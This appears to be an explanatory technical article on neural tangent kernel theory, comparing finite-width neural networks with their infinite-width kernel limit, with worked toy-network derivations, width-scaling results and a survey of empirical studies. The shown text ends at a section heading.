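# Finite-width neural networks compared with their infinite-width kernel limit, and why an intermediate width can perform best

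## What is the infinite-width kernel predictor, and what counts as a deviation from it?

The width of a neural network is the number of units in each hidden layer. As the layers grow wider, with depth and training data fixed, training by small gradient steps approaches regression with a fixed kernel, which has a closed-form solution. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved the central result and named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Every practical network has finite width and so departs from this solution to some degree, sometimes for the better. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared the two on image classification. The kernel beat plain fully connected networks, some convolutional networks beat their kernels, and one convolutional architecture did best at an intermediate width.

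### Networks and gradient descent

A network is a function f(x) of an input x, say the pixels of an image, with adjustable numbers inside it called parameters or weights. With one hidden layer of width n and a single output, it reads

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x),

where the sum runs over the n hidden units. Unit i takes a weighted sum of the input with weights wᵢ, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function φ, and adds the result to the output with weight vᵢ. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Deeper networks feed one hidden layer into the next. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, the number of channels plays the part of width.

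The training set consists of inputs xₐ with targets yₐ (for classification, numbers that encode the classes). The squared loss adds up the errors:

L = ½ Σₐ (f(xₐ) − yₐ)².

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each parameter θₚ a small step down the slope of the loss L, to θₚ − η ∂L/∂θₚ, where η is the learning rate, or step size. As the steps shrink, the motion approaches a continuous path called gradient flow, dθₚ/dt = −∂L/∂θₚ.

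### The training equation

What matters in the end is the function and not the weights, and the chain rule converts the motion of the weights into the motion of the function. The slope of the loss in the direction of one parameter is

∂L/∂θₚ = Σₐ (f(xₐ) − yₐ) ∂f(xₐ)/∂θₚ.

The output at any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set, changes at the rate df(x)/dt = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(dθₚ/dt). Putting the first expression into the second and collecting the derivatives gives

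df(x)/dt = −Σₐ Θ(x, xₐ) (f(xₐ) − yₐ), where Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much a correction to the output at x′ also shifts the output at x. If the network's prediction at xₐ is too low, training on that example raises the output at every x where Θ(x, xₐ) is positive, in proportion to that value.

This equation holds for a network of any width and assumes only small steps. It is difficult to use because Θ depends on the current weights and changes with them. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) also gives an equation of motion for Θ. That equation contains a new quantity built from second derivatives of the network, which has its own equation of motion, and in general the chain of equations does not close. For a finite network, Θ is called the empirical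 NTK. It is random at the start because the weights are random, and it changes during training.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, use a toy network in which all of this fits on one line. It has one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a single training input, x = 1:

f = (u · v)/√n.

Here u holds the n weights into the hidden layer and v the n weights out of it, and all 2n entries start as independent standard normal numbers. The derivative of f with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ/√n, and with respect to vᵢ it is uᵢ/√n. With one input the kernel is a single number, the sum of the squares of these derivatives:

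Θ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n.

The squares of the 2n entries of u and v each have mean 1, so Θ has mean 2 at every width. In a particular draw, Θ will differ from 2. For example, when n = 2, u = (1, −0.5) and v = (0.4, 1.2), the network starts at f = −0.14 with a kernel of 1.425. In a wide network, Θ is close to 2 because it averages over many squares.

The training equation for a target y is df/dt = −Θ (f − y). If Θ stayed at 2, the solution would be f = y + (f₀ − y) e^(−2t), where f₀ is the initial output. In the actual network, Θ changes during training because the lengths of u and v change, but the change in Θ shrinks as n grows. The example has only one input, so it can show the size of deviations but not their effect on accuracy on new inputs.

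### Kernel regression and the closed-form solution

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. It is an inner product of features computed from each input, and for the NTK those features are the gradients of the network's output. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs X, f(x) = Σₐ cₐ k(x, xₐ), with the coefficients cₐ chosen to reproduce the training targets y. If K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, the coefficients are K⁻¹y and the prediction is k(x, X) K⁻¹ y. Practitioners often add a small constant, called a ridge, to the diagonal of K before inverting it, which improves stability but means the predictor no longer fits the training targets exactly.

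Now suppose that Θ does not change during training, and let K = Θ(X, X). The vector of training errors r = f(X) − y then obeys dr/dt = −K r, which has the solution r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0). Inserting this into the training equation for an arbitrary x and integrating over time gives

f(x, t) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the function that the network computes before training and I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training set, and each pattern decays at its own rate, set by its eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limiting kernel. The first three were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern, nearly a constant function, therefore dies away some forty times faster than the second. Ending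 training early leaves the slowest patterns unlearned, and since those tend to be the noisier ones, Jacot and colleagues saw here a theoretical motive for early stopping.

If K is invertible and training runs on without end, the exponential disappears and

f(x) = Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)].

The first term is kernel regression without a ridge penalty. When Θ is the NTK of an infinitely wide network, this term is the kernel predictor. The bracketed term is the remaining effect of the random initialization. It is zero at every training input, but elsewhere it is generally nonzero for any single initialization and averages to zero over many. A single infinitely wide network therefore generally differs from the kernel predictor away from the training data, and only the average over many such networks matches it.

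### The limit theorems of 2018 and 2019

The formula assumes that the kernel stays constant, so the theorems must show that this holds for wide networks. They build on an older result about untrained networks. Before training, the output is a sum of n independent random contributions, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as n grows. The outputs at any set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and a covariance that depends on the inputs and the architecture. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and this one is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP).

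The NNGP kernel is the covariance of f₀(x) and f₀(x′). Conditioning the Gaussian process on the training targets gives a predictor whose mean is kernel regression with this kernel. This is the prediction of an infinitely wide Bayesian network, which averages over all settings of its weights, favoring those that fit the data better. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent produces the same distribution of functions if it trains only the last layer. If it trains all layers, the predictor uses the NTK instead, and the resulting functions are in general not samples from any Bayesian posterior. In the toy network, the NNGP kernel is 1 and the NTK is 2. These kernels give the same predictor because they are proportional, which is peculiar to networks with neither nonlinearity nor bias terms.

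Jacot and colleagues proved two things about the NTK. At the random start, it converges to a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. That kernel follows from a recursion over layers,

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) + Θ⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) · Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′),

in which Σ is the NNGP kernel of the layer and Σ̇ is the average product of the slopes φ′ at the two inputs. The first summand is the contribution of the newest layer's weights, and the second is the contribution of all earlier layers, passed back through the nonlinearity. Their other theorem concerns training: over any fixed stretch of training time, the kernel stays at its starting value as the width goes to infinity. Each hidden unit's activation changes by a vanishing amount, but there are so many units that together they still change the output enough to fit the data.

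The proofs assume gradient flow, a finite dataset and a fixed depth, and they take the hidden widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. The training theorem also requires a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative. This formally excludes ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues used ReLU in their experiments and did not think the smoothness condition was strictly necessary.

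The 2019 paper recast the result in terms of weights. Replace the network by its first-order expansion around the initial weights θ⁰:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + Σₚ (∂f₀(x)/∂θₚ)(θₚ − θₚ⁰).

This linearised network is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input. Its derivatives with respect to the weights stay constant during training, so its kernel does too, and the closed-form solution holds exactly at any width, with the empirical NTK at initialisation in place of Θ. Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between a network and its linearisation stays small throughout training and vanishes as the width grows. Their proof covers gradient descent with finite step sizes and hidden layers that widen together.

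Their theorem assumes that the limiting kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue λmin and that the learning rate is below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The loss is the squared error on the full training set, with no penalty on the weights. The constants in the bound depend on the depth and the number of training examples, so both must stay fixed as the width grows. Lewkowycz and colleagues put the critical learning rate, above which gradient descent on the linearised network diverges, at 2/λmax. The two thresholds nearly agree when λmax is much larger than λmin, as it usually is, but they differ by a factor of two in the toy network.

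Experiments in the same paper suggest that networks of practical width can come close to the limit. Across 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, each trained on 128 examples, the mean and spread of the outputs followed the Gaussian formula throughout training. A residual convolutional network with 1,024 channels tracked its linearisation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. However, the discrepancy grew with dataset size, and the learning rates were deliberately small. Lee and colleagues concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate in the linearised regime. A year later, Lewkowycz and colleagues objected that practitioners often use learning rates at which the linearised network would diverge.

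### Two parameterisations

The factor 1/√n in front of the sum is part of the NTK parameterisation, in which the initial weights have variance of order one and the network formula divides by the square root of the width. Most code uses the standard parameterisation, which drops the factor from the formula and gives the initial weights a variance of order 1/n. Both produce the same distribution over functions before training, and so the same NNGP.

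The two parameterisations differ under gradient descent because their derivatives differ. In the standard parameterisation, the toy network is f = u · v, with entries of variance 1 in u and 1/n in v. Its kernel is |u|² + |v|², whose mean, n + 1, grows without limit as the width n increases. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case, in which the NTK diverges and the largest stable learning rate falls in proportion to 1/n. Scaling the learning rate down by that factor restores a finite limit, and the 2019 theorem then holds in this parameterisation too. With a suitable learning rate for each layer, the two parameterisations follow identical training paths.

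In practice people use one learning rate for all layers, and the two versions then follow somewhat different paths in training. A penalty on squared weights also makes them train differently, because the same function has weights of different sizes in each version.

### Kernel regime and feature learning

A network is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, when its empirical NTK hardly changes during training. Large width is only one way to produce this regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model with adjustable parameters behaves like its linearisation if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough scale factor. An infinitely wide network also need not be lazy under scalings other than the NTK's.

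In feature learning, the opposite of lazy training, the hidden representations change appreciably to suit the data, and the empirical NTK changes with them. An infinitely wide network in the NTK parameterisation does not learn features, so inputs that the architecture and random initialisation make similar stay similar, whatever their labels. Bahri and colleagues call feature learning "weak" when the kernel changes little relative to its initial value, which is typical at large finite width and small learning rate. Theory is much less complete for larger changes. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, still describe feature learning as an active field of research and central to explaining why networks outperform the NNGP and need fewer examples.

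### Bias and initialisation variance

Two networks with the same architecture and the same data end up as different functions if they start from different random weights. Part of their test error comes from this alone. Fix the training set, train many networks from independent starts, and write f̄ for the average of their outputs. For a test input x with target y,

average of (f(x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))².

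The cross term drops out because f − f̄ averages to zero. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) defines the bias as the first part taken over all test points, and the initialisation variance as the second part taken over the same points. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of E separately trained networks, has the same bias and 1/E of the variance. According to the same paper, most of the variance comes from initialisation when networks have more parameters than data points and the labels contain little noise.

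Bias in this sense includes noise in the test labels and every error that comes from having this training set and not another. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) therefore treats the variance over datasets separately. The split over initialisations is the relevant one for comparing widths on one fixed dataset, and experimenters can estimate it directly. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) does so by averaging, over test inputs, each network's squared distance from the ensemble mean. Ensembles outperformed single networks in both the lazy and the feature-learning regime.

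Increasing the width does not remove all the variance due to initialisation. The initial function f₀ is random even at infinite width, and the bracketed term in the closed-form solution carries this randomness into the trained network. The kernel predictor is a mean, so it does not have this variance. A single finite network is therefore at a disadvantage in any comparison with the kernel predictor, for a reason unrelated to the network's kernel. The 2020 experiments of Lee and colleagues address this by ensembling and by "centering", which subtracts the network's initial output from its later ones.

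### Where deviations come from

Apart from that handicap, a finite network can deviate from the kernel predictor for three reasons: its kernel is random at initialization, the kernel changes during training, or the training procedure doesn't meet the conditions of the theorems.

Jacot and colleagues showed the first two in a small experiment. They drew ten random networks of depth four at width 500 and ten at width 10,000, and plotted the NTK between one fixed point and all others on a circle. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but the individual kernels varied more at width 500. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the kernel had grown clearly in the narrower networks and barely in the wider ones. A larger kernel acts like a larger learning rate, which Jacot and colleagues suggested was why their smaller networks converged faster in a further test.

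The linearised network helps separate these two effects. It starts with the same random kernel as the finite network, but its kernel stays fixed during training. Under training conditions that the theorems allow, a difference between the finite network and its linearisation comes from the kernel changing during training. The random initialisation accounts for any difference between the linearisation and the kernel predictor.

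Both effects fade with width if depth and dataset stay fixed, but departures caused by the training procedure may not. A learning rate above the critical value can change the kernel substantially even in a very wide network. L2 regularisation penalises squared weights, which pulls them towards zero, whereas a ridge added to the NTK in effect penalises their distance from their initial values, so the two lead to different solutions. Early stopping produces a deviation from the fully trained kernel predictor, but the network does not necessarily leave the kernel regime. The closed-form solution covers every time t, so evaluating it at the stopping time gives the exact kernel counterpart of the early-stopped network.

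## How large are the deviations, and how fast do they shrink with width?

The random spread of the initial kernel and the kernel's motion during training both shrink as the width n grows, but at different rates. Short calculations give both exactly for the toy network f = (u · v)/√n.

### The toy network at finite width

The kernel of the toy network is Θ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n, a sum of 2n squared standard normal numbers divided by n. Each square has variance 2, so the variance of Θ is 2n · 2/n² = 4/n. Θ therefore has mean 2 and standard deviation 2/√n, so its relative spread is 1/√n, which is 10% at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000.

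Gradient flow moves u at the rate −(f − y)v/√n and v at the rate −(f − y)u/√n. The squared lengths |u|² and |v|² therefore each change at the rate −2f(f − y), which gives

dΘ/dt = −(4/n) f (f − y).

Outputs and targets have the same typical size at every width, so the kernel's motion falls as 1/n. Combining this equation with df/dt = −Θ(f − y) shows that Θ² − 4f²/n stays constant during training. Once the network has fitted its target, the kernel is

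Θ_end = √(Θ₀² + 4(y² − f₀²)/n),

where Θ₀ and f₀ are the initial kernel and output. Starting from Θ₀ = 2 and f₀ = 0 with a target of 1, the kernel ends at about 2.01 for width 100. Training has changed it by 0.5%, far less than the 10% by which it varies from one random start to the next. At width 2 the motion is large. The draw worked out earlier, with a kernel of 1.425, ends at 2.00 if the target is 1.

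### Counting powers of the width

Deep nonlinear networks have no such closed formulas. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, gave a rule that finds the power of n without computing the quantity itself. It applies to what they call correlation functions. These are averages, over random initialisations, of products of the network's output and its derivatives with respect to the weights. Every derivative must come in a pair that shares an index, and the index runs over all the weights. The average kernel is an example, with two factors:

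E[Σₚ (∂f(x₁)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x₂)/∂θₚ)].

To apply the rule, draw a dot for each of the m factors and a line between any two factors that share an index. The dots fall into connected groups, or clusters. If n_e clusters have an even number of dots and n_o have an odd number, the average grows no faster than n to the power

s = n_e + n_o/2 − m/2.

A network with one hidden layer shows where the terms come from. Each of the m factors has a prefactor of 1/√n and a sum over the n hidden units. The prefactors multiply to n^(−m/2). An average of independent, zero-mean Gaussian weights vanishes unless the weights match up in pairs, and each match between two factors forces their sums to run over the same unit. A shared derivative does the same. Since each factor has exactly one output weight to match, the factors tied to a common unit always come in even numbers. An even cluster can therefore keep a free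 sum, which contributes a factor of n. Odd clusters have to merge with each other, at best in pairs that share one free sum, so each contributes at most √n. Feynman diagrams, a tool from physics, keep track of these pairings in deeper networks.

The kernel's time derivative is the case that matters most here. Under gradient flow the weights move along the gradient of the loss, so differentiating Θ(x₁, x₂) produces terms of the form

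Σₚ,q (∂²f(x₁)/∂θₚ∂θ_q) (∂f(x₂)/∂θₚ) (∂f(x′)/∂θ_q) f(x′),

where x′ is a training input. There are four factors. The first three form one cluster, because the second derivative shares an index with each of the other two, and the undifferentiated f(x′) stands alone. With n_e = 0, n_o = 2 and m = 4, the exponent is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. Terms that contain the target in place of f(x′) have an odd number of factors and average to zero. The toy network agrees: f² has mean 1 at the start, so the average of dΘ/dt is −4/n.

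Dyer and Gur-Ari also showed that taking further time derivatives never raises the exponent of n. The average change in the kernel after any fixed training time is therefore of order 1/n, provided that the kernel has a convergent Taylor series in time and that the series and the large-width limit can be taken in either order. Earlier proofs gave only the weaker bound of 1/√n, although experiments had already suggested 1/n. The argument extends to stochastic gradient descent and to networks whose layers widen together.

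The rule is a theorem for deep networks without nonlinearities, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinearity, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. For other deep networks Dyer and Gur-Ari stated it as a conjecture and tested it on networks with three hidden layers, with widths from 128 to 8,192 and 1,000 initialisations at each width. These are some of the exponents they fitted:

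| Average over initialisations | n_e, n_o, m | Bound | No nonlinearity | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two outputs | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.003 | −0.02 |
| Kernel | 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kernel's rate of change | 0, 2, 4 | −1 | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| One third derivative paired with three first derivatives | 1, 0, 4 | −1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.98 |

The last row shows that the rule is an upper bound, and some quantities shrink faster. The rule also doesn't give the coefficient in front of the power of n, so it isn't enough to determine whether a deviation at width 500 is 1% or 50%.

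The rule does not show that the variance of the initial kernel, E[Θ²] − E[Θ]², shrinks with width, because it bounds each term only by a constant. Andreassen and Dyer (2020), in *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that the constant parts cancel for networks without nonlinearities and for networks with one hidden layer, leaving a variance of order 1/n, as in the toy network. They expect the same for deep nonlinear networks, and their measurements on convolutional networks with three hidden layers agree.

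### A hierarchy of equations

The counting rule concerns averages over many networks. In *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, Huang and Yau (2019) proved a bound that holds for nearly every individual network. Up to logarithmic factors, the kernel of a fully connected network of width n changes at a rate of at most (1 + t)/n at training time t. The proof assumes that the nonlinearity is smooth, which excludes ReLU, and that any small group of training inputs is linearly independent.

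The proof works with the chain of equations that begins with the training equation. Write K₂ for the NTK and define each further kernel from the one before,

Kᵣ₊₁(x₁, …, xᵣ, x′) = Σₚ (∂Kᵣ(x₁, …, xᵣ)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ).

Each kernel then drives the change of its predecessor:

dKᵣ/dt = −Σₐ Kᵣ₊₁(…, xₐ)(f(xₐ) − yₐ).

In the toy network, K₃ = 4f/n and K₄ = 4Θ/n, so the chain closes after two steps. In general the chain never ends, but every two further levels bring another factor of 1/n. Huang and Yau therefore cut it at an even level p by holding Kₚ constant. For a fixed training time, the error in the outputs on the training data shrinks as n^(−p/2). The guarantee covers training times up to a limit that grows somewhat more slowly than √n and is shorter when the kernel has small eigenvalues.

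Keeping K₃ and K₄ at their initial values and dropping everything beyond them gives the leading correction to the kernel, which Dyer and Gur-Ari wrote out explicitly. With a single training input it reads

Θ(t) − Θ₀ ≈ −K₃ ∫₀ᵗ Δ(t′) dt′ + K₄ ∫₀ᵗ Δ(t′) ∫₀^t′ Δ(t″) dt″ dt′,

where Δ(t) = (f₀ − y)e^(−Θ₀t) is the training error of the linearised network. For the toy network with Θ₀ = 2 and f₀ = 0, K₃ is zero and K₄ is 8/n. The double integral tends to y²/8, so the predicted change is y²/n. The exact formula for Θ_end gives the same value to this order. Everything on the right-hand side is available before training starts, so the formula predicts from the initial weights alone how the kernel will begin to adapt to the data.

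### From the kernel to the test loss

A moving kernel changes the predictions, and the change has an expansion in powers of 1/n:

f(x, t) = f⁽⁰⁾(x, t) + f⁽¹⁾(x, t)/n + …

Here f⁽⁰⁾ is the linearised evolution and f⁽¹⁾ is the leading effect of the kernel's motion. Substituting this into the squared loss on the test set, Andreassen and Dyer obtained

L_test(f) = L_test(f⁽⁰⁾) + (1/n) Σ (f⁽⁰⁾(x) − y) f⁽¹⁾(x) + …,

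with the sum over test examples. The gap in test loss between a network and its linearisation thus shrinks as 1/n. Its sign depends on the direction of the correction. If f⁽¹⁾ tends to oppose the errors that the linearised network makes on test points, the finite network does better, and otherwise it does worse. The expansion allows both, so it cannot settle in advance whether finite width helps on a benchmark. A lone 1/n term also makes the loss approach its limit from one side only, so a best intermediate width requires some further effect.

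This comparison leaves out the randomness of the initial kernel, because a network and its linearisation share that kernel. The randomness shifts a single network's predictions away from those of the infinite-width kernel by an amount of order 1/√n, in a direction that varies between initialisations. The resulting variance adds a term of order 1/n to the average squared error.

The same kernel error can matter much more in one network than in another of equal width, because kernel regression inverts the kernel matrix. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) treats networks with frozen random features and a trained last layer, fitted with a ridge γ. For these networks, the accuracy of the expansion depends on the size of (K̄ + γI)⁻¹ΔK, where K̄ is the average kernel matrix and ΔK is the deviation from it. Width affects ΔK, but small eigenvalues of K̄ amplify the deviation and a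 larger ridge damps it. For handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed the two largest eigenvalues as 0.0457 and 0.00108. A kernel error of 0.0005 is about 1% of the first but nearly half of the second.

### Convolutional networks

By 2020 several groups had found that finite convolutional networks outperform their infinite-width kernels, while other work showed that these networks improve as they get wider. The two findings seemed hard to reconcile, and Andreassen and Dyer asked whether convolutional networks follow different scaling laws from fully connected ones. Without nonlinearities, the scaling laws are the same. A convolution is a sum over the positions of its filter, so a linear convolutional network is a sum of fully connected ones, and the number of terms doesn't depend on the number of channels. The counting rule therefore still holds, with n as the number of channels.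 The same argument covers skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, and global average pooling. For deep nonlinear convolutional networks, the rule is again a conjecture supported by experiments.

The experiments used two classes of MNIST digits, zeros and ones, with ten training examples of each. At initialisation, the kernel's rate of change fell as n^(−α), with fitted values of α between 0.96 and 1.08 across networks with one or three hidden layers, tanh or ReLU, and three choices of architecture. For the total change in the kernel by the end of training, α varied more, from 0.84 to 1.15 for the same architectures, and was 0.71 in one network with max pooling, which the proofs do not cover.

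Part of this scatter comes from small widths, where terms of order 1/n² and higher still matter. Andreassen and Dyer report that the 1/n law often appears only at widths well above 32, and that leaving out the narrower networks brought the fitted exponent closer to 1. The fits also had to avoid an instability in networks with global average pooling, whose kernels began to oscillate late in training while the loss had large spikes. This began later in wider networks and at smaller learning rates.

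The test of the loss gap used a convolutional network with four hidden layers and tanh units, trained to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 with 100 training images per class. The network was compared with its linearisation at every step, and the results were averaged over 60 runs. At step 280 the finite network had the lower test loss. Both models began to overfit after about 2,000 steps, and at step 10,000 the linearised network had the lower test loss. The gap shrank as 1/n at both steps, and the accuracy gap behaved in the same way.

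The finite network looked superior when both models were stopped at its best step. Andreassen and Dyer do not regard this as a true performance gap, because the two models reach their best accuracy at different times. The finite network at its best step also beat the linearised network trained to the end, but that comparison mixes the effect of width with the effect of early stopping. The experiment reconciles the earlier findings, since a finite network can perform better or worse than its limit and still approach it at the rate 1/n. It covers one small task with little training data, so the step at which the sign of the difference changes is specific to that setting.

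### Depth divided by width

All the results so far hold the depth d fixed while the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both vary in fully connected ReLU networks. They measured the kernel's randomness by the ratio E[Θ(x, x)²]/E[Θ(x, x)]², which equals 1 when the kernel is not random at all and 1 + 1/n in the toy network. In a ReLU network of depth d,

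E[Θ(x, x)²]/E[Θ(x, x)]² ≍ e^(5d/n),

where ≍ means equal up to constant factors that depend on neither depth nor width. For five layers of width 1,000 the exponential is 1.03, and for fifty layers of width 100 it is about 12. If depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes. If the layers differ in width, the sum of 1/n over all layers takes the place of d/n, so a single narrow layer can dominate.

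The exponential arises because each layer multiplies the signal and its gradients by a random factor with fluctuations of order 1/√n, and these fluctuations compound over d layers.

Depth has a stronger effect on the kernel's motion. For a single gradient step on one training example, Hanin and Nica found an average relative change in Θ(x, x) of order

(d²/(n n₀)) e^(5d/n)

per unit of learning rate, where n₀ is the input dimension. At fixed depth this is the 1/n law again. While d/n is small, doubling the depth quadruples the motion, so it takes four times the width to compensate. The result covers only the diagonal of the kernel at the first step, and Hanin and Nica left open whether larger batches and pairs of different inputs behave in the same way.

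Earlier work by Hanin and others had shown that gradient-based training of such networks is numerically unstable unless the depth-to-width ratio d/n is fairly small. Hanin and Nica therefore conjectured a regime of "weak feature learning" in which depth and width are both large and d/n is small but not zero. In this regime, they expected the network to be stable enough to train and its kernel to still adapt to the data.

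### Computing the coefficient

Predicting the size of a deviation requires the coefficient of 1/n as well as the exponent. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) gives a method for computing this coefficient for fully connected networks with any common nonlinearity. Dyer and Gur-Ari's diagrams give only a power of n. Guillen and colleagues assign a formula to every line and vertex, so summing the permitted diagrams gives an equation for the correction in each layer in terms of the previous layer. Solving these equations layer by layer from the input gives the average kernel as Θ + Θ⁽¹⁾/n, along with the kernel's variance and its correlation with the outputs. They also derived the corresponding equations for the higher kernels that govern training.

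Guillen and colleagues tested the method by sampling 100,000 random networks at each of several widths, with the smooth nonlinearity GeLU, and averaging the kernels at the fourth layer. The corrected formula agreed closely with the sampled average from widths of about 20 upwards, where the infinite-width value was visibly off. This does not conflict with Andreassen and Dyer's finding that widths must lie well above 32, because they fitted a power law to the kernel's change over a whole training run, whereas Guillen and colleagues tested a computed correction to the average kernel before training.

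The method gives no finite-width correction to the average of Θ(x, x), at any order in 1/n, when the nonlinearity satisfies φ(λz) = λφ(z) for every positive λ, as ReLU does. The toy network is an example, since its nonlinearity is the identity, and its mean kernel is 2 at every width. Hanin and Nica, among others, had already established the ReLU case by a different method. Individual ReLU networks still scatter around the mean. The average kernel does need a correction when the two inputs differ. Guillen and colleagues sampled five million networks and confirmed both this correction and its absence when the inputs are the same. Since predictions depend on how the kernel relates different inputs, finite ReLU networks still deviate from the kernel predictor on average.

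The same equations also describe how the average kernel changes with depth. At infinite width, only a particular variance of the initial weights keeps signals and gradients from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth. Guillen and colleagues proved that this variance also stabilises the statistics of the NTK at finite width. In ReLU networks of width 200 and up to 30 layers, the average kernel grew linearly with depth at that variance and exponentially above it. They ran all their numerical checks on untrained, fully connected networks.

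### Are practical widths near the limit?

The widths that proofs require are far larger than any in use. Huang and Yau proved that a width of order (N/λ)³ is enough for gradient flow to fit N training examples at an exponential rate, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives explicit numbers for a similar guarantee, with a proof checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, a smooth bounded nonlinearity and an initial output of exactly zero. For tanh and a 99% probability of success, it requires a width between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ for 16 training points and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ for 32. Nearly all of this width is needed to limit the kernel's motion, since controlling the random initialization alone requires only 10⁸ to 10⁹.

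Such widths are sufficient but not necessary, and a bound that covers the worst case at every step can exceed the width needed in practice by many orders of magnitude. The residual network of Lee and colleagues stayed close to its linearisation with only 1,024 channels, though at a small learning rate. In other measurements, networks of practical size have followed their linearisations less closely.

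Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested three predictions of the kernel regime. They first checked a condition under which natural gradient descent, which uses curvature information, provably converges fast. The condition requires the network's derivatives to stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the initial weights. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 16 synthetic training points failed it even at a width of 10 million. A ten-layer WideResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections and many channels, missed the threshold by many orders of magnitude on 400 CIFAR-10 images, and the gap grew with more data. The convergence guarantee is therefore unavailable at any width they could reach. These failures do not prove that the networks train outside the kernel regime, because the condition is only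 sufficient for fast convergence.

Their next test used bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward of that action. NTK theory prescribes how much the algorithm should explore. In networks of practical size, the prescribed amount was so large that the algorithm hardly used what it had learned and often did no better than choosing at random. Raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no noticeable difference. This is evidence against using the theory's constants at such widths, but only indirect evidence about how far the network's predictions are from the infinite-width limit.

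In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found that individual hidden units barely move in very wide networks, while the total movement of the last hidden layer does not vanish. The toy network behaves the same way. With f₀ = 0 and a target of 1, each of the n entries of u moves by about 1/(2√n), so the whole vector moves a distance of about 0.5 at every large width. At width 10,000 the length of u is about 100, and the kernel changes by only 0.005%. The hidden layer as a whole can therefore move while the network stays close to the kernel limit, and only the change in the kernel or in the predictions measures a departure from that limit.

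Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, compared predictions directly and found that adding a layer changed the error of a trained network and the error of the matching kernel regression by different amounts. They concluded that the equivalence between the two does not hold well in practice. They also found that a Gaussian process kernel that ignores training gave nearly the same errors as the NTK, but this similarity between the kernels does not show how far a finite network is from either.

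In the remaining test, which bears most directly on trained networks of ordinary size, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on several tasks in turn and measured how far the weights moved relative to their initial size. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this movement approached zero as the width grew, and the network forgot less of its earlier tasks, as expected in the kernel regime. WideResNets also forgot less as they grew wider, but only when training on each task was brief. When they were trained to high accuracy, forgetting no longer fell with width, and the weights still moved substantially at widths beyond those in common use.

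## Do finite networks beat their kernels?

A finite network can be more or less accurate on new data than its kernel predictor. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), which gave the first practical algorithm for computing the NTK of a convolutional network exactly, found that infinitely wide networks were not much worse than finite ones. Lee and colleagues (2020) found that which performs better depends on the architecture and on whether the kernel is compared with one network or with the average of many.

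### Design of the 2020 study

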